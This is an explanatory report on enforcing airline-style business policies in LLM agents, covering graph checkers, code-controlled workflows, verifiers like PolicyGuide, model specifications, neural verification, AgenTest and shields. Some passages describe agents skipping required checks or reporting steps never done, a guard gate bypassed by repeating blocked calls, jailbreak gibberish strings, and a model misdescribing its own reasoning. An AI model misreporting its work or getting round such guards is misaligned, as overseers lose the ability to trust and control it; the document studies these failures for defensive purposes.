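Many developers build agents as graphs, using frameworks such as LangGraph and Google ADK. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts the graph from four of these frameworks and runs six checks on it. Five of them look for exits that no path reaches, dead ends, loops that a case can enter but never leave, tool steps that name no tool, and branching steps whose arrows lack conditions. The sixth looks for a human approval step. An optional version of the sixth check deletes the approval steps and searches for a path to a sensitive tool, as the engineer did with "Confirm the delay".

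When a check fails, Agentproof usually gives a path that shows the fault. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends replies. Urgent emails still get answers, so the developer could easily miss the mistake in testing.

Agentproof can also combine the graph with an automaton, such as the two-state machine for R2, and search through pairs of a graph step and a machine state. For R2, the search would begin at the start of the graph with the machine in "customer not identified" and report a violation if it reached an account change with the machine still in that state. A 12-step graph and a two-state machine give at most 24 pairs, so the search is quick.

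Writing the rule correctly is harder. Agentproof's policy language mostly expresses what must happen after an event, which is awkward for rules like R2. One sample policy, "Deploy approval", requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one, so it would accept a deployment that nobody had approved yet.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows. It found structural faults in 5 and no human approval step in 10, though some of those 10 arguably didn't need one. The team wrote the workflows and deliberately included mistakes, so these counts don't measure how common such faults are. A more telling result is that the static check found a missing review step that ten random runs of the same workflow had not exposed. The structural checks were also fast, taking about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 steps.

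### The graph has to control what runs

These results are about the graph, and they apply to the agent only if it can't do anything the graph doesn't allow. Xavier and colleagues assume that the framework runs exactly the graph they extracted. They warn that some frameworks let a program add agents or change transitions during a run, which requires repeating the checks. The same problem occurs in offices, because people can usually deviate from the official workflow, as van der Aalst and colleagues point out.

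Even a graph that controls the whole run can guarantee very little. The airline could draw its whole agent as a single step in which the model may call any tool, followed by the end. This graph has no dead ends or unreachable steps, but the order of P1 is entirely up to the model, because checks on the graph don't cover what the model does within a step.

Developers have tried three main arrangements, which give the graph different amounts of control:

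| Arrangement | What decides the next step | What a check of the graph guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs the procedure and calls the model for particular steps | The program | Every run follows a checked path |
| The agent acts while an outside verifier tracks its place in the graph | The model, with instructions from the verifier | Only as much as the verifier can judge correctly and enforce |
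| The procedure is text in the agent's prompt | The model | Nothing about the run |

### Code that calls the model

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the first kind, developed at Alibaba. An expert writes the procedure as source code, and the program calls a language model only for limited jobs such as interpreting an error log.

For P1, the program would look up the flight and stop if it was on time. Otherwise it would compute the compensation, have the model write the offer, have the model classify the customer's reply as yes or no, and record the answer. The model could misread the reply, or write the wrong amount if the program let the model fill it in. But the model couldn't make the program offer compensation before looking up the flight.

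Qiu and colleagues tested their agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning tasks with many constraints. They report that 35.56% of its plans met every constraint, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a system of several cooperating agents, and 10.40% for a standard agent that chooses each action itself. But it violated constraints stated in users' requests, such as a budget, more often than ATLAS did (336 violations compared with 265). Code guarantees only the constraints written into it, and Qiu and colleagues had put most of their effort into coding unstated ones, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice.

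Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It reports 11 violations of the unstated constraints in 1,000 plans, but it also reports that about 46% of the plans failed at least one of those constraints, which would require more than 450 violations. The program's pass rates also match whole numbers of plans out of 180, the size of the benchmark's validation set, rather than out of 1,000. The improvement may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

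One program used in production diagnoses Java servers that have run out of memory. The diagnosis involves copying the server's memory to a file, which briefly freezes the server, so the copying should happen only after the server has stopped receiving customers' traffic. About six times a quarter, the copy was made too early. Qiu and colleagues added a condition that prevents the program from continuing while the server is still receiving traffic, and the number of early copies fell to zero. The condition is a rule in the Manifesto's sense, and the program enforces it during the run at a fixed point in the workflow.

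*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang et al., 2026) argues more generally for letting code control the workflow. If an agent has to fetch and summarise eight web pages, a three-line loop will do it eight times, while a model that runs the loop itself may fetch one page twice or stop after six. If a model chooses the right next step 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through 50 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time. A coded loop avoids this problem, though the calculation overstates it because real agents recover from some errors.

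Their design is looser than a fixed workflow. The program can prompt the model to select the next stage and then branch on its output. That output can also trigger functions that make further model calls, so the full graph of calls is determined only during the run. An engineer can check in advance that the program offers only permitted stages and that each loop has a maximum number of steps. Checking every possible sequence may be much harder, because there is no complete graph to search.

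Qi and colleagues report that their agent completed 86.8% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, in at most 15 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The leaderboard entries come from other teams' setups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having code control the workflow.

### Showing the agent one step at a time

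A milder option is to leave the agent its tools but show it only one step of the procedure at a time. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested this in 15,475 trials on SOP-Bench, a benchmark of business procedures such as classifying dangerous goods. In one condition, the agent had the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, a server gave it the same text step by step, waiting for the agent to report each result before sending the next step.

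When the procedure was in the prompt, agents sometimes got the right answer without carrying it out. On a business-vetting task, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that skipped most or all of the prescribed checks. Giving agents the procedure one step at a time cut this share to between 0% and 8%. The table shows results for 12 procedures, where "followed" means the agent called at least half of the expected tools.

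| Model | Followed the procedure, prompt → steps | Correct and followed, prompt → steps | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

The smallest model benefited most, apparently because it had trouble working out the sequence from a long document. Its gain in correct answers is statistically significant only when counting those that followed the procedure. The three larger models lost a few correct answers. The company gets a record of each step, but at 2.1 to 2.9 times the cost.

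Requiring at least half of the expected tools is a lenient test of whether an agent followed a procedure, and it ignores the tools' order. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 did slightly worse with step-by-step delivery than with the prompt. They say no strict measure is reliable, because the benchmark doesn't list which tools each task actually needs.

The server also moves to the next step when the agent reports that it has finished the current one. It sets the order in which the agent sees the instructions, but an agent could still report a check it never made. For P1, a stricter server would check the tool log for the flight look-up before releasing the next step.

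Hiding the later steps made mistakes in the procedure more harmful. In a pilot, the customer-service procedure listed the test for escalating a case before the test for whether it was resolved, and agents escalated cases they had already resolved. They scored 14 percentage points lower than agents given the whole procedure in a prompt, who could read ahead and correct for the bad order. The step records showed where the runs went wrong, and reordering the tests narrowed the gap to 4 points.

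### PolicyGuide

PolicyGuide, which Kang and colleagues described in August 2026, uses an outside verifier. It is meant to catch mistakes that PolicyGuard, their earlier judge, misses by running only before changes. τ²-bench's telecom policy has a good example. To collect an overdue bill, the agent must:

1. check that the bill is overdue;
2. check the amount;
3. send the customer a payment request;
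4. tell the customer to look for the request;
5. take the payment once the customer accepts;
6. verify that the bill is paid before telling the customer so.

A guard that runs before changes can act at steps 3 and 5. It cannot detect that the agent has skipped step 6, because no change follows that step to trigger the guard.

Kang and colleagues classified every requirement in the three policies by hand, counting a requirement as ordered if it makes an action wait for the outcome of another required action. Ordered requirements make up 54.0% of the telecom policy but only 4.7% of the airline policy and 3.6% of the retail policy. R2 and R3 probably wouldn't count as ordered, since a guard can check at the moment of the change whether the agent has what it needs.

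GPT-5.4 turned each policy into a workflow graph, with 158 steps for the airline, 104 for retail and 127 for telecom. Software then checked that every step was reachable, that the tools existed, and that each tool for making changes had a step authorising it. The only warning on the final graphs was that no path authorised a telecom tool for switching off roaming. This was correct, because the policy never tells the agent to switch roaming off. The researchers also compared each graph with its policy by hand.

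A second model, the verifier, runs after each customer message and before the agent replies. It looks up where each request stands in the graph and moves forward through the steps that the conversation and tool results show to be complete. It stops at the first incomplete step and tells the agent what to do next. Ordinary code stores each request's position, so the verifier doesn't have to keep track of it.

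Kang and colleagues compared pass^4 with that of the same GPT-5.4 agent without a guard and with PolicyGuard:

| Setting | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Mean | 42% | 46% | 62% |

Nearly all of the advantage over PolicyGuard comes from telecom, where most of the ordered requirements are. The differences in airline and retail are small enough to be due to chance. This is good evidence that the two kinds of policy need different tools. An airline whose policy is mostly conditions on changes would gain little from tracking the agent's position.

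### The same graph as text

Kang and colleagues tested whether a well-organised graph alone could explain the telecom gain by putting the same graph in the agent's prompt and removing the verifier. They also tried a verifier that had the original policy text but no graph. The retail and telecom results below come from smaller sets of 40 tasks, so they differ from those above.

| pass^4 | Agent alone | Graph in the prompt | Verifier without graph | Verifier with graph |
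|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 57.5% | 35.0% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Telecom | 25.0% | 32.5% | 35.0% | 67.5% |

Providing the graph as text raised scores slightly in two settings but lowered them substantially in retail. In telecom, the graph and the verifier each helped little on their own, but using them together more than doubled the score.

Putting the graph in the prompt changed how the agent worked. Two of the researchers wrote a separate list of the steps each telecom task requires, in order, and checked 160 conversations per system against it. Without help, the agent got 79 right and followed the procedure in 28 of those. With the graph in its prompt, it got 78 right and followed the procedure in 63. PolicyGuide got 142 right and followed the procedure in 90. Over a third of PolicyGuide's successes therefore still broke the procedure, even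 though the graph had passed its checks.

PolicyGuide only advises the agent, so a disallowed change can still go through. If the agent tries to make a change that its current position in the workflow doesn't allow, the system removes the call and the verifier explains what is missing. The gate that blocks these calls then switches off until the customer's next message, so the agent can make the change by repeating the call. In a stress test, Kang and colleagues forced the agent to repeat a blocked change ten times in each of 13 conversations, and all 130 attempts went through. The verifier is also a model, so it can misjudge whether a step is complete.

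To guarantee that the agent follows the procedure, a verifier would provably have to run before every action that could be the agent's first departure from it, including ordinary messages to the customer. The verifier would also have to judge each action correctly and be able to block it. PolicyGuide runs mainly when the customer writes, so the agent can depart from the procedure between customer messages.

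PolicyGuide is also slow and fairly expensive. Its verifier adds 34 to 56 cents per conversation, compared with about a cent for PolicyGuard on airline tasks with the same model. The average telecom conversation takes about four minutes instead of 46 seconds. The extra time and expense may be worthwhile for a troubleshooting call that would otherwise fail, but they aren't for a customer who wants to change a seat.

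### Requests that don't fit

A procedure covers the cases its author thought of. Suppose a customer complains about a delay and adds that it made her miss a connection, so she needs a hotel tonight. If P1 runs as code, it will correctly confirm the delay, offer her $50 and record her answer, but it won't get her a hotel.

The experiments also show this drawback. When Schabert and Peters hid the later steps, accuracy fell by 21.6 points on video classification and by 14.0 points on one version of referral abuse detection. Both procedures branch in ways that seem to require looking ahead. Qiu and colleagues found that their program and a free agent both failed on open-ended science tasks such as growing plants, where no fixed procedure could account in advance for what the agent would discover. Qi and colleagues accept that exploratory work may go better with the model in charge.

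An outside verifier handles a customer who changes the subject better. PolicyGuide keeps a separate position in the graph for each request, so the agent can deal with a hotel request and then return to one about compensation. This still depends on the graph having a path for hotel requests. In 10 of its 18 failures on the telecom test, the verifier sent the customer to a human even though the policy offered a repair.

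However the procedure is arranged, it needs a deliberate exit for cases that don't fit. Another of Qiu and colleagues' production programs traces crashes in an Android app to the responsible team. If it can't match a crash to any source code, it passes the case to a person instead of having the model guess. This check and a similar one later in the program reduced false reports from about 30% to 8%. For the airline, the exit might be a transfer to staff, which is safe but expensive if many customers need it.

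The airline could also write only the part of P1 that involves money as code. One function would look up the flight and, only if it was late, compute the compensation and create a numbered offer. A second would record the customer's answer and require a valid offer number. The agent could talk about hotels, apologise and call these functions whenever they were useful, but it couldn't record an answer to an offer that didn't exist. Two short functions are much easier for an engineer to check than a graph of every possible conversation. The model could still promise a customer $500 in an ordinary message, so the payment system should also refuse to pay without an offer number.

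## Policies held in a trained model

Once the airline has its two offer functions, code determines whether a compensation offer exists and whether anyone can record an answer to it. The learned policy in the model's weights still determines everything else, including whether the model calls the functions and what it tells the customer.

The weights are a very long list of numbers. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a computer multiplies and adds these numbers in much the same way whatever the customer says. In a program for P1, an engineer can find, change or delete the line that tests whether the flight was late, but the model has no such line for P1 or for R1. Many of the weights that help it refuse a basic economy change probably also help it with unrelated tasks, such as spelling. Cedar's analyser needs separate rules and a soundness checker needs separate steps, so neither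 can check the weights.

### Running a rule, reading it and training on it

Suppose the airline lowers R4's refund limit from $500 to $300. If the limit is in the gate's code, changing it there is enough to make the gate block the next refund that would take a customer above $300.

If the limit is in the prompt, the model gets the new number and will probably follow it. Qi and colleagues point out that a prompt can state a constraint but can't enforce it. In their example, a model given more than twenty instructions, on matters such as how to name files and what order to write them in, follows some and has lost others by the fifth step. They argue that past some point, each new rule competes with the others for the model's attention. The airline agent in the NOMOS tests had the whole policy in its prompt and still broke a rule in two thirds of its ungated changes. PolicyGuide's workflow graph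 lowered retail scores when the agent had it only as text.

If the airline trained the model on its policy, editing the policy document doesn't change the model's behavior until the airline retrains it. Even then, the model may sometimes recall the old limit, much as Shi and colleagues worried that models would recall fees from public benchmarks.

AI developers use written specifications in training on a much larger scale. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. They write that the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training, but that the behaviour might not always reflect it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's equivalent document "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, usually up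 to three months ahead of what its models do, so it isn't meant to describe any current model exactly.

OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec:

- Training may lag behind changes to the document.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it.
- Training can't cover every situation.
- A model can produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons.

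The last of these would be especially hard for the airline to notice. Suppose it trains an agent on conversations in which basic economy customers always mention how little they paid, and the correct response is always to refuse the change. The agent might learn to refuse customers who mention a low price. It would handle every training conversation correctly but change a basic economy ticket for someone who never mentioned the price. The airline wouldn't find the problem by rereading R1.

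OpenAI says that techniques such as deliberative alignment, which it introduced in December 2024, help but aren't a complete solution. In this method, a model answers requests with the relevant safety rules in its prompt and writes out its reasoning. Another model grades the answers against the rules. Developers then train the first model on the good examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them. The trained model generates the recalled rule, the reasoning and the final action, and it can make a mistake in any of them, even though the result can look very much like a program applying a rule.

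Training a model on a rule can also teach it something broader. Askell and colleagues give the example of training Claude to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even in unusual cases where this doesn't serve the person. They worry that Claude could learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people, and then act that way in other conversations. The same rule written in ordinary code would not affect other conversations.

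Much of the text in these documents would be hard to check even if models followed it perfectly. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes Anthropic's constitution as mostly broad standards rather than rules. Under SBVR, many of these standards would probably count as business policy, its term for guidance too loose to test directly. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Cedar's analyser can find a refund that one policy permits and another forbids, but no comparable search exists for conflicts between values.

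The Model Spec contains hard rules, which OpenAI says users and developers can't override. Similarly, in Cedar, a policy that forbids a request overrides all policies that permit it. Cedar's software enforces that priority on every request, but a model has to learn the Spec's priorities and apply them correctly each time.

### Treating the weights as a program

Static analysis applies in principle to a trained model, because the weights and the code that multiplies them are together a program. A model with a fixed maximum input length and numbers of limited precision is finite, so a checker could try every input, as in Hamlen and colleagues' example of a program limited to 100 steps.

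In practice, nobody can try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens is

100,000^1,000 = 10^5000.

The observable universe is usually estimated to contain around 10^80 atoms. A thousand tokens is short for an agent, since a written policy alone can be longer.

The size of this number doesn't by itself rule out verification, because a verifier can cover a whole range of inputs in one proof, just as someone can prove that x² is never negative without trying every value of x. But the verifier needs an exact statement to prove. For R1, the airline could come fairly close to one: after any input that contains a tool result giving a booking's fare as basic economy, the model never produces a call that changes that booking. Every term here refers to strings of text that a computer can recognise.

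"Harmful" has no such definition, and neither does "personal data" in R5. The airline could instead use a classifier, a second model that labels whether each message contains personal data. A proof would then show only that the agent never writes anything the classifier labels as personal data, so the passenger in 14C might still be identifiable.

Another difficulty is that the exact statement for R1 is probably false. A language model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z_i, then converts the scores into probabilities:

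p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Since e raised to any power is positive, every token gets a nonzero probability, apart from rounding, including the tokens that spell out a forbidden call. If the software picks each token at random according to these probabilities, the forbidden call is always possible, though it may be extremely unlikely.

The airline could have the software always choose the most probable token. R1 would then have to hold for all the inputs it covers, most of which are gibberish. Researchers have repeatedly found strings of apparent gibberish that get models to do things they normally refuse. A perfect verifier would therefore probably report a counterexample that no ordinary customer would type. The counterexample would be useful if attackers can reach the agent, but it wouldn't tell the airline how the agent treats ordinary customers. Limiting the proof to plausible messages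 would require a formal definition of "plausible".

### What verifiers have proved about neural networks

Researchers have proved facts about smaller neural networks. They often do this by calculating the range of values that each part of the network can take. For example, suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x − y), where x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1. Then 2x − y lies between −1 and 2, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The verifier carries such ranges forward through the network until it gets a range for the final output. If every value in that range is acceptable, the network's output is acceptable for every input in the starting ranges.

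The ranges are often wider than necessary, because this simple method ignores how neurons depend on each other. The verifier may then have to split the problem into cases, such as one where 2x − y is negative and one where it isn't. A network with 300 such neurons could have up to 2^300 cases (about 2 × 10^90), so a lot of the research is about how to avoid checking most of them.

In 2017 Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and used it on networks of that size from ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One property they checked requires the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when an intruding aircraft is far away and much slower. The inputs were a handful of numbers such as distance, angle and speed, so an engineer could write "far away and much slower" as a few inequalities.

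By the mid-2020s, verifiers such as α,β-CROWN could prove some properties of image classifiers with millions of parameters. The usual property is local robustness, which means that changes to a particular photograph below a certain size cannot change the label the classifier gives it. Each proof covers only that photograph and small changes to it.

This is a long way from proving R1 for an agent. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and they produce text one token at a time, with each token feeding into the next. It is also unclear what would count as a harmless small change, since "You may cancel my flight" and "You may not cancel my flight" differ by only one word. These difficulties help explain why *SoK*, the survey of formal methods, called static verification of a whole system containing a language model impractical for now.

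### Recovering rules from a trained policy

If the weights contain no separate rules, someone might still be able to extract some. Those rules might determine what the agent does or only describe what it usually does, and the airline can rely on a proof about them only if they determine what it does.

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, extracted decision trees from policies trained by reinforcement learning. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, for example on whether the ball in the video game Pong is to the left of the paddle. The method fits a tree to the moves of a trained neural network that plays well. It then runs the tree in the game, records the move the network would have made in each situation the tree reached, and fits a new tree. It gives extra weight to situations where a wrong move would greatly lower the score.

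Bastani and colleagues proved that one of their decision trees never loses a toy version of Pong, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The proofs apply to the system's behavior because the trees themselves played the game and controlled the cart. If an engineer keeps using the original network, the tree only describes it, and the network can still lose in situations where the two choose different actions.

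The games could also be described with a few numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. The airline would first have to turn a conversation into a short list of facts that a tree could test. It would then have a written set of rules much like those NOMOS compiles, and would probably still need a language model to talk to the customer.

In a 2025 interpretability study, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated roughly how large the answer would be, another computed that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. That method is correct, but the model had not used it.

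Tracing is better evidence of what caused an output than the model's own account, because researchers can change an internal signal and see whether the output changes as they expect. But a trace explains only how the model handled one prompt or a family of similar ones, and the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A trace of one refused booking change wouldn't show that the model would refuse the next one for the same reason. Tracing could still reveal a bad reason for a refusal that the airline wouldn't have thought to test, such as the customer mentioning a low price.

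### AgenTest: mining the rules an agent should follow

Companies have extracted rules from old software for decades, often because the rules are scattered through millions of lines of code and the people who wrote it have left. *AGENTEST* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. Its tool, AgenTest, uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's prompt and tool definitions, not from the model's weights, and then to suggest other rules that the agent's type of business would normally expect.

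In the paper's main example, Alice asks an airline agent to add a bag to a reservation that belongs to Bob. The agent adds the bag and charges Bob's credit card. The prompt requires the agent to identify the customer and the tool requires a reservation number, but neither requires the customer to own the reservation. R2 doesn't require this either.

AgenTest turns each rule into specifications with three parts: the circumstances, the customer's request, and what the agent must or must not do. For instance, τ²-bench's airline allows a cancellation on any of four grounds:

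- The customer booked within the last 24 hours.
- The airline cancelled the flight.
- The ticket is for business class.
- The customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

This produces four specifications in which the agent may cancel, one for each ground, and two in which it must refuse. In both refusal cases the first three grounds are false, and the customer either has no insurance or has insurance that doesn't cover the reason for cancelling. A test in which only one ground failed wouldn't show whether the agent refuses when it should, since another ground could still make the cancellation legitimate.

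For the airline, retail and telecom settings together, AgenTest produced 551 specifications. Human reviewers judged 88.0% of them correct, but the quality depended on the source:

| Source of the specification | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | 68 | 100% |
| Prompt | 261 | 91.2% |
| The language model's knowledge of the business | 222 | 80.6% |

Some of the mistakes were rules with no basis in their source, such as refusing to deliver to post office boxes. Others contradicted the policy or left out one of its conditions.

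AgenTest then creates a database and a simulated customer for each specification. The customer makes the request plainly at first, then tries different approaches in later rounds, such as giving consent before the agent has listed the details, or missing a condition by a narrow margin. Quan and colleagues tested agents based on two fairly small, cheap models and reviewed the results by hand. They counted each violated specification once, however many times the agent violated it:

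| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications violated | 89 | 121 |
| Rule written nowhere in the prompt or tool definitions | 45 | 44 |
| Written rule that the agent ignored | 27 | 32 |
| Written rule that the agent tried to follow but misapplied | 17 | 45 |

Three other testing methods, including τ²-bench's own tasks, found 26 and 49 violations between them.

These counts leave out a rule, stated in all three prompts, that forbids the agent to send a message and call a tool in the same turn. Quan and colleagues excluded it because the agents break it whichever specification a test is about, so counting it would have added the same violation to every testing method's results. The DeepSeek agents broke the rule in 69.3% of the plain tests and the Qwen agents in 32.2%, which shows that even a simple, explicit instruction in a prompt may have little effect.

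The mined rules state what the agents should do, which makes them useful for testing. They don't govern the agents' behaviour, and the violations show that some don't describe it accurately. Because the rules don't depend on the model's weights, a company can rerun the same tests when it changes its model. Retesting seems necessary, since the Qwen agents misapplied far more of the written rules than the DeepSeek agents did.

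A mined rule can govern behaviour if an engineer puts it in a gate or a tool. In the plain tests, 85% of AgenTest's checks were deterministic conditions on tool calls and database records. Quan and colleagues suggest using the same kind of check to guard tools while the agent runs. A check that the customer owns the reservation would have stopped Alice's bag from going on Bob's booking, whatever the model decided. An engineer should review such a rule before putting it in place, because a mistaken one would block legitimate customers instead of just causing a false alarm in a test.

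### What a clean test record can show

Without a proof, the airline can test the agent and estimate how often it breaks a rule. Asking the agent is a poor substitute for testing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that a model may often take an action that it says, when asked directly, would harm real people.

Even a small error rate per call creates a substantial chance of a violation over a long run. An agent that complies on 99% of its calls gets through 50 independent calls without a violation only about 60.5% of the time. For 99% of such runs to be free of violations, the agent would have to comply on about 99.98% of its calls. Real errors often cluster, because an agent that has misread the policy may repeat the same mistake. For a given error rate per call, clustering leaves more runs free of violations but increases the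 number of violations in the runs that have them.

Suppose the airline tests 3,000 independent runs and finds no violations. The true rate could still be above zero. If each run has a probability p of containing a violation, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%.

A simple approximation is 3/n. The airline can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 contains a violation. At a million conversations a year, that could still mean up to about 1,000 with a violation. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rule. A few wrongly changed basic economy tickets may cost less than the staff time needed to prevent them, but a regulator is unlikely to accept leaks of personal data for that reason.

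The calculation also depends on how the airline chooses its tests. If it runs 50 different tasks 60 times each, it has 3,000 runs, but they provide much less evidence about new kinds of request than 3,000 different tasks would. Treating each task as a single observation gives an upper limit of about 6%.

AgenTest shows that an agent's measured violation rate can depend heavily on the simulated customers used to test it. In the first round, customers made their requests plainly, and the DeepSeek agents violated the specification under test in 6 of 504 runs, or 1.2%. Over all three rounds, including those with more awkward customers, the rate was 7.7%, which implies about 11% for the two later rounds alone. The agents and specifications were the same throughout. An airline that tested only with straightforward customers might therefore underestimate how often its agent would violate the specification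 with real ones.

AgenTest also missed 20 violations on the DeepSeek agents and 25 on the Qwen agents that the other three methods found. It had tested all the specifications involved, but one at a time. Most of the missed violations came from long conversations with several goals, such as booking a flight and then asking for compensation. An agent that follows R3 in a short test may still break it after 20 minutes of discussing something else.

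The airline must also be able to recognise a violation when it happens. In about 60% of the runs where AgenTest found a violation, the final database alone was not enough to identify it. If the airline checked only the database and caught 40% of violations, 3,000 runs with no detected violations would put the upper bound on the true violation rate at about 0.25% instead of 0.1%.

Tests based on a written specification can still show where training has failed. OpenAI has released a small set of scenarios meant to cover as many statements in its Model Spec as possible. A failed test shows that the model's behavior doesn't match the document in at least one case, but a pass is weaker evidence because the model may behave differently when someone phrases the same request another way.

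### Shielding a learned policy

A shield is a gate that uses a model of the environment to keep a learned policy out of dangerous situations. Researchers developed the idea largely for agents trained by reinforcement learning, such as robots. A shield requires information about which situations are dangerous and what each action might lead to, but not about the policy's weights.

Suppose a customer wants to move to a later flight, and the airline wants to make sure that she never ends up with no seat at all. The agent can cancel her old seat, hold a seat on the new flight, or wait. Other customers may buy the last seat on the new flight at any moment. An engineer can work backwards from the bad outcome:

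1. The customer has no seat and the new flight is full. This is the outcome to avoid, so the engineer marks it as unsafe.
2. The customer has no seat but the new flight has one left. Whatever the agent does, somebody else might buy that seat first, so this situation is unsafe too.
3. The customer has her old seat. The agent can safely wait or try to hold a new seat, so this situation is safe. Cancelling the old seat could lead to one of the unsafe situations, so the shield will block it.
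4. The customer has both seats. The agent can now cancel the old one safely.

More generally, let S_0 be all the situations except the bad ones. Each further set is

S_(k+1) = {s in S_k : at least one action from s keeps every possible next situation in S_k}.

The engineer repeats this until the set stops shrinking. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent inside the final set. In this example, the shield stops the agent from cancelling the old seat until the agent has the new one.

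A simpler gate that intervened only at the last moment would fail here, because the final step before the bad outcome may be another customer's purchase, which the gate can't block. Shielding also handles the half-finished change described earlier, where a gate allows a cancellation and then blocks the new booking. The engineer calculates the safe situations before the run, and the shield checks each action during it.

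The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as modeled. If the airline switches to a smaller aircraft and removes passengers, the customer may lose her new seat even though the shield worked as designed. Engineers can extend the model to include unlikely events like this, and Ray notes that probabilistic shields exist for environments that involve chance. These shields need reasonable probability estimates, which the airline may have for aircraft changes but probably not for attempted fraud.

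The shield must also be able to identify the current situation. Ray points out that shields traditionally depend on both a finite model and conditions that can be checked without error. Seats and fares can be checked this way because they are in a database. R5 can't, and a shield that relies on a judge model to check it will repeat the judge's mistakes.

Even the seat example involves some judgment. A customer who wants to cancel her trip should be able to do so without first taking a seat on another flight, so the shield has to determine from the conversation whether she wants to change her booking or cancel it. The airline could avoid this problem by providing separate tools for exchanging seats and canceling trips, with a button for the customer to confirm each cancellation.

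### Cases that no rule foresaw

Rules and shields work only for situations that somebody anticipated, which is the best argument for leaving some decisions to a learned policy. Suppose a passenger collapses at an airport and a hospital asks the airline for the emergency contact in her booking. The hospital isn't on the list of approved addresses, so R5 forbids the agent from sending the contact. A person at the service desk would understand at once that whoever wrote R5 was thinking about data leaks and would almost certainly want an exception.

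Askell and colleagues make this argument for Claude, comparing it with experienced senior professionals, whom we trust to use their judgment instead of following a checklist. They want Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rule they might have written, and to act well where such a rule would fail. OpenAI similarly wants its models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

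AgenTest provides a modest test of this hope, since about half of the DeepSeek agents' violations concerned unwritten rules. The agents often failed to infer these rules, even one as basic as not changing another customer's booking. But roughly 180 of the correct specifications came from general knowledge of the business. If the 45 violated specifications were all among these, the tests exposed no failure on about three quarters of them. Stronger models may well do better, and running the same tests on them would be useful.

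A model with better judgment still couldn't work out the $500 figure in R4, because the airline could just as reasonably have chosen $400. OpenAI argues more broadly that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make in ethics and values, and that people need explicit rules so that they can debate and revise them.

Attackers can also exploit the agent's ability to make exceptions, for example by pretending to be a hospital and telling the same story about a collapsed passenger. Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules make most sense when errors are severe, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would encourage manipulation. All three conditions apply to R5. The last also applies to R1 and R4, since customers have a reason to talk the agent into a refund or a free change.

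The airline could let the agent recognise an exception without letting it approve one. The agent would explain the hospital's request to a staff member, who would call the hospital on a number from a public directory and add its address to the approved list. The gate would then allow the message. This is close to EU-Rent's "pre-authorised" level of enforcement, where someone with authority may allow an exception beforehand. Asking staff would be slower than letting the agent decide, and the airline would need someone available to answer in an emergency.
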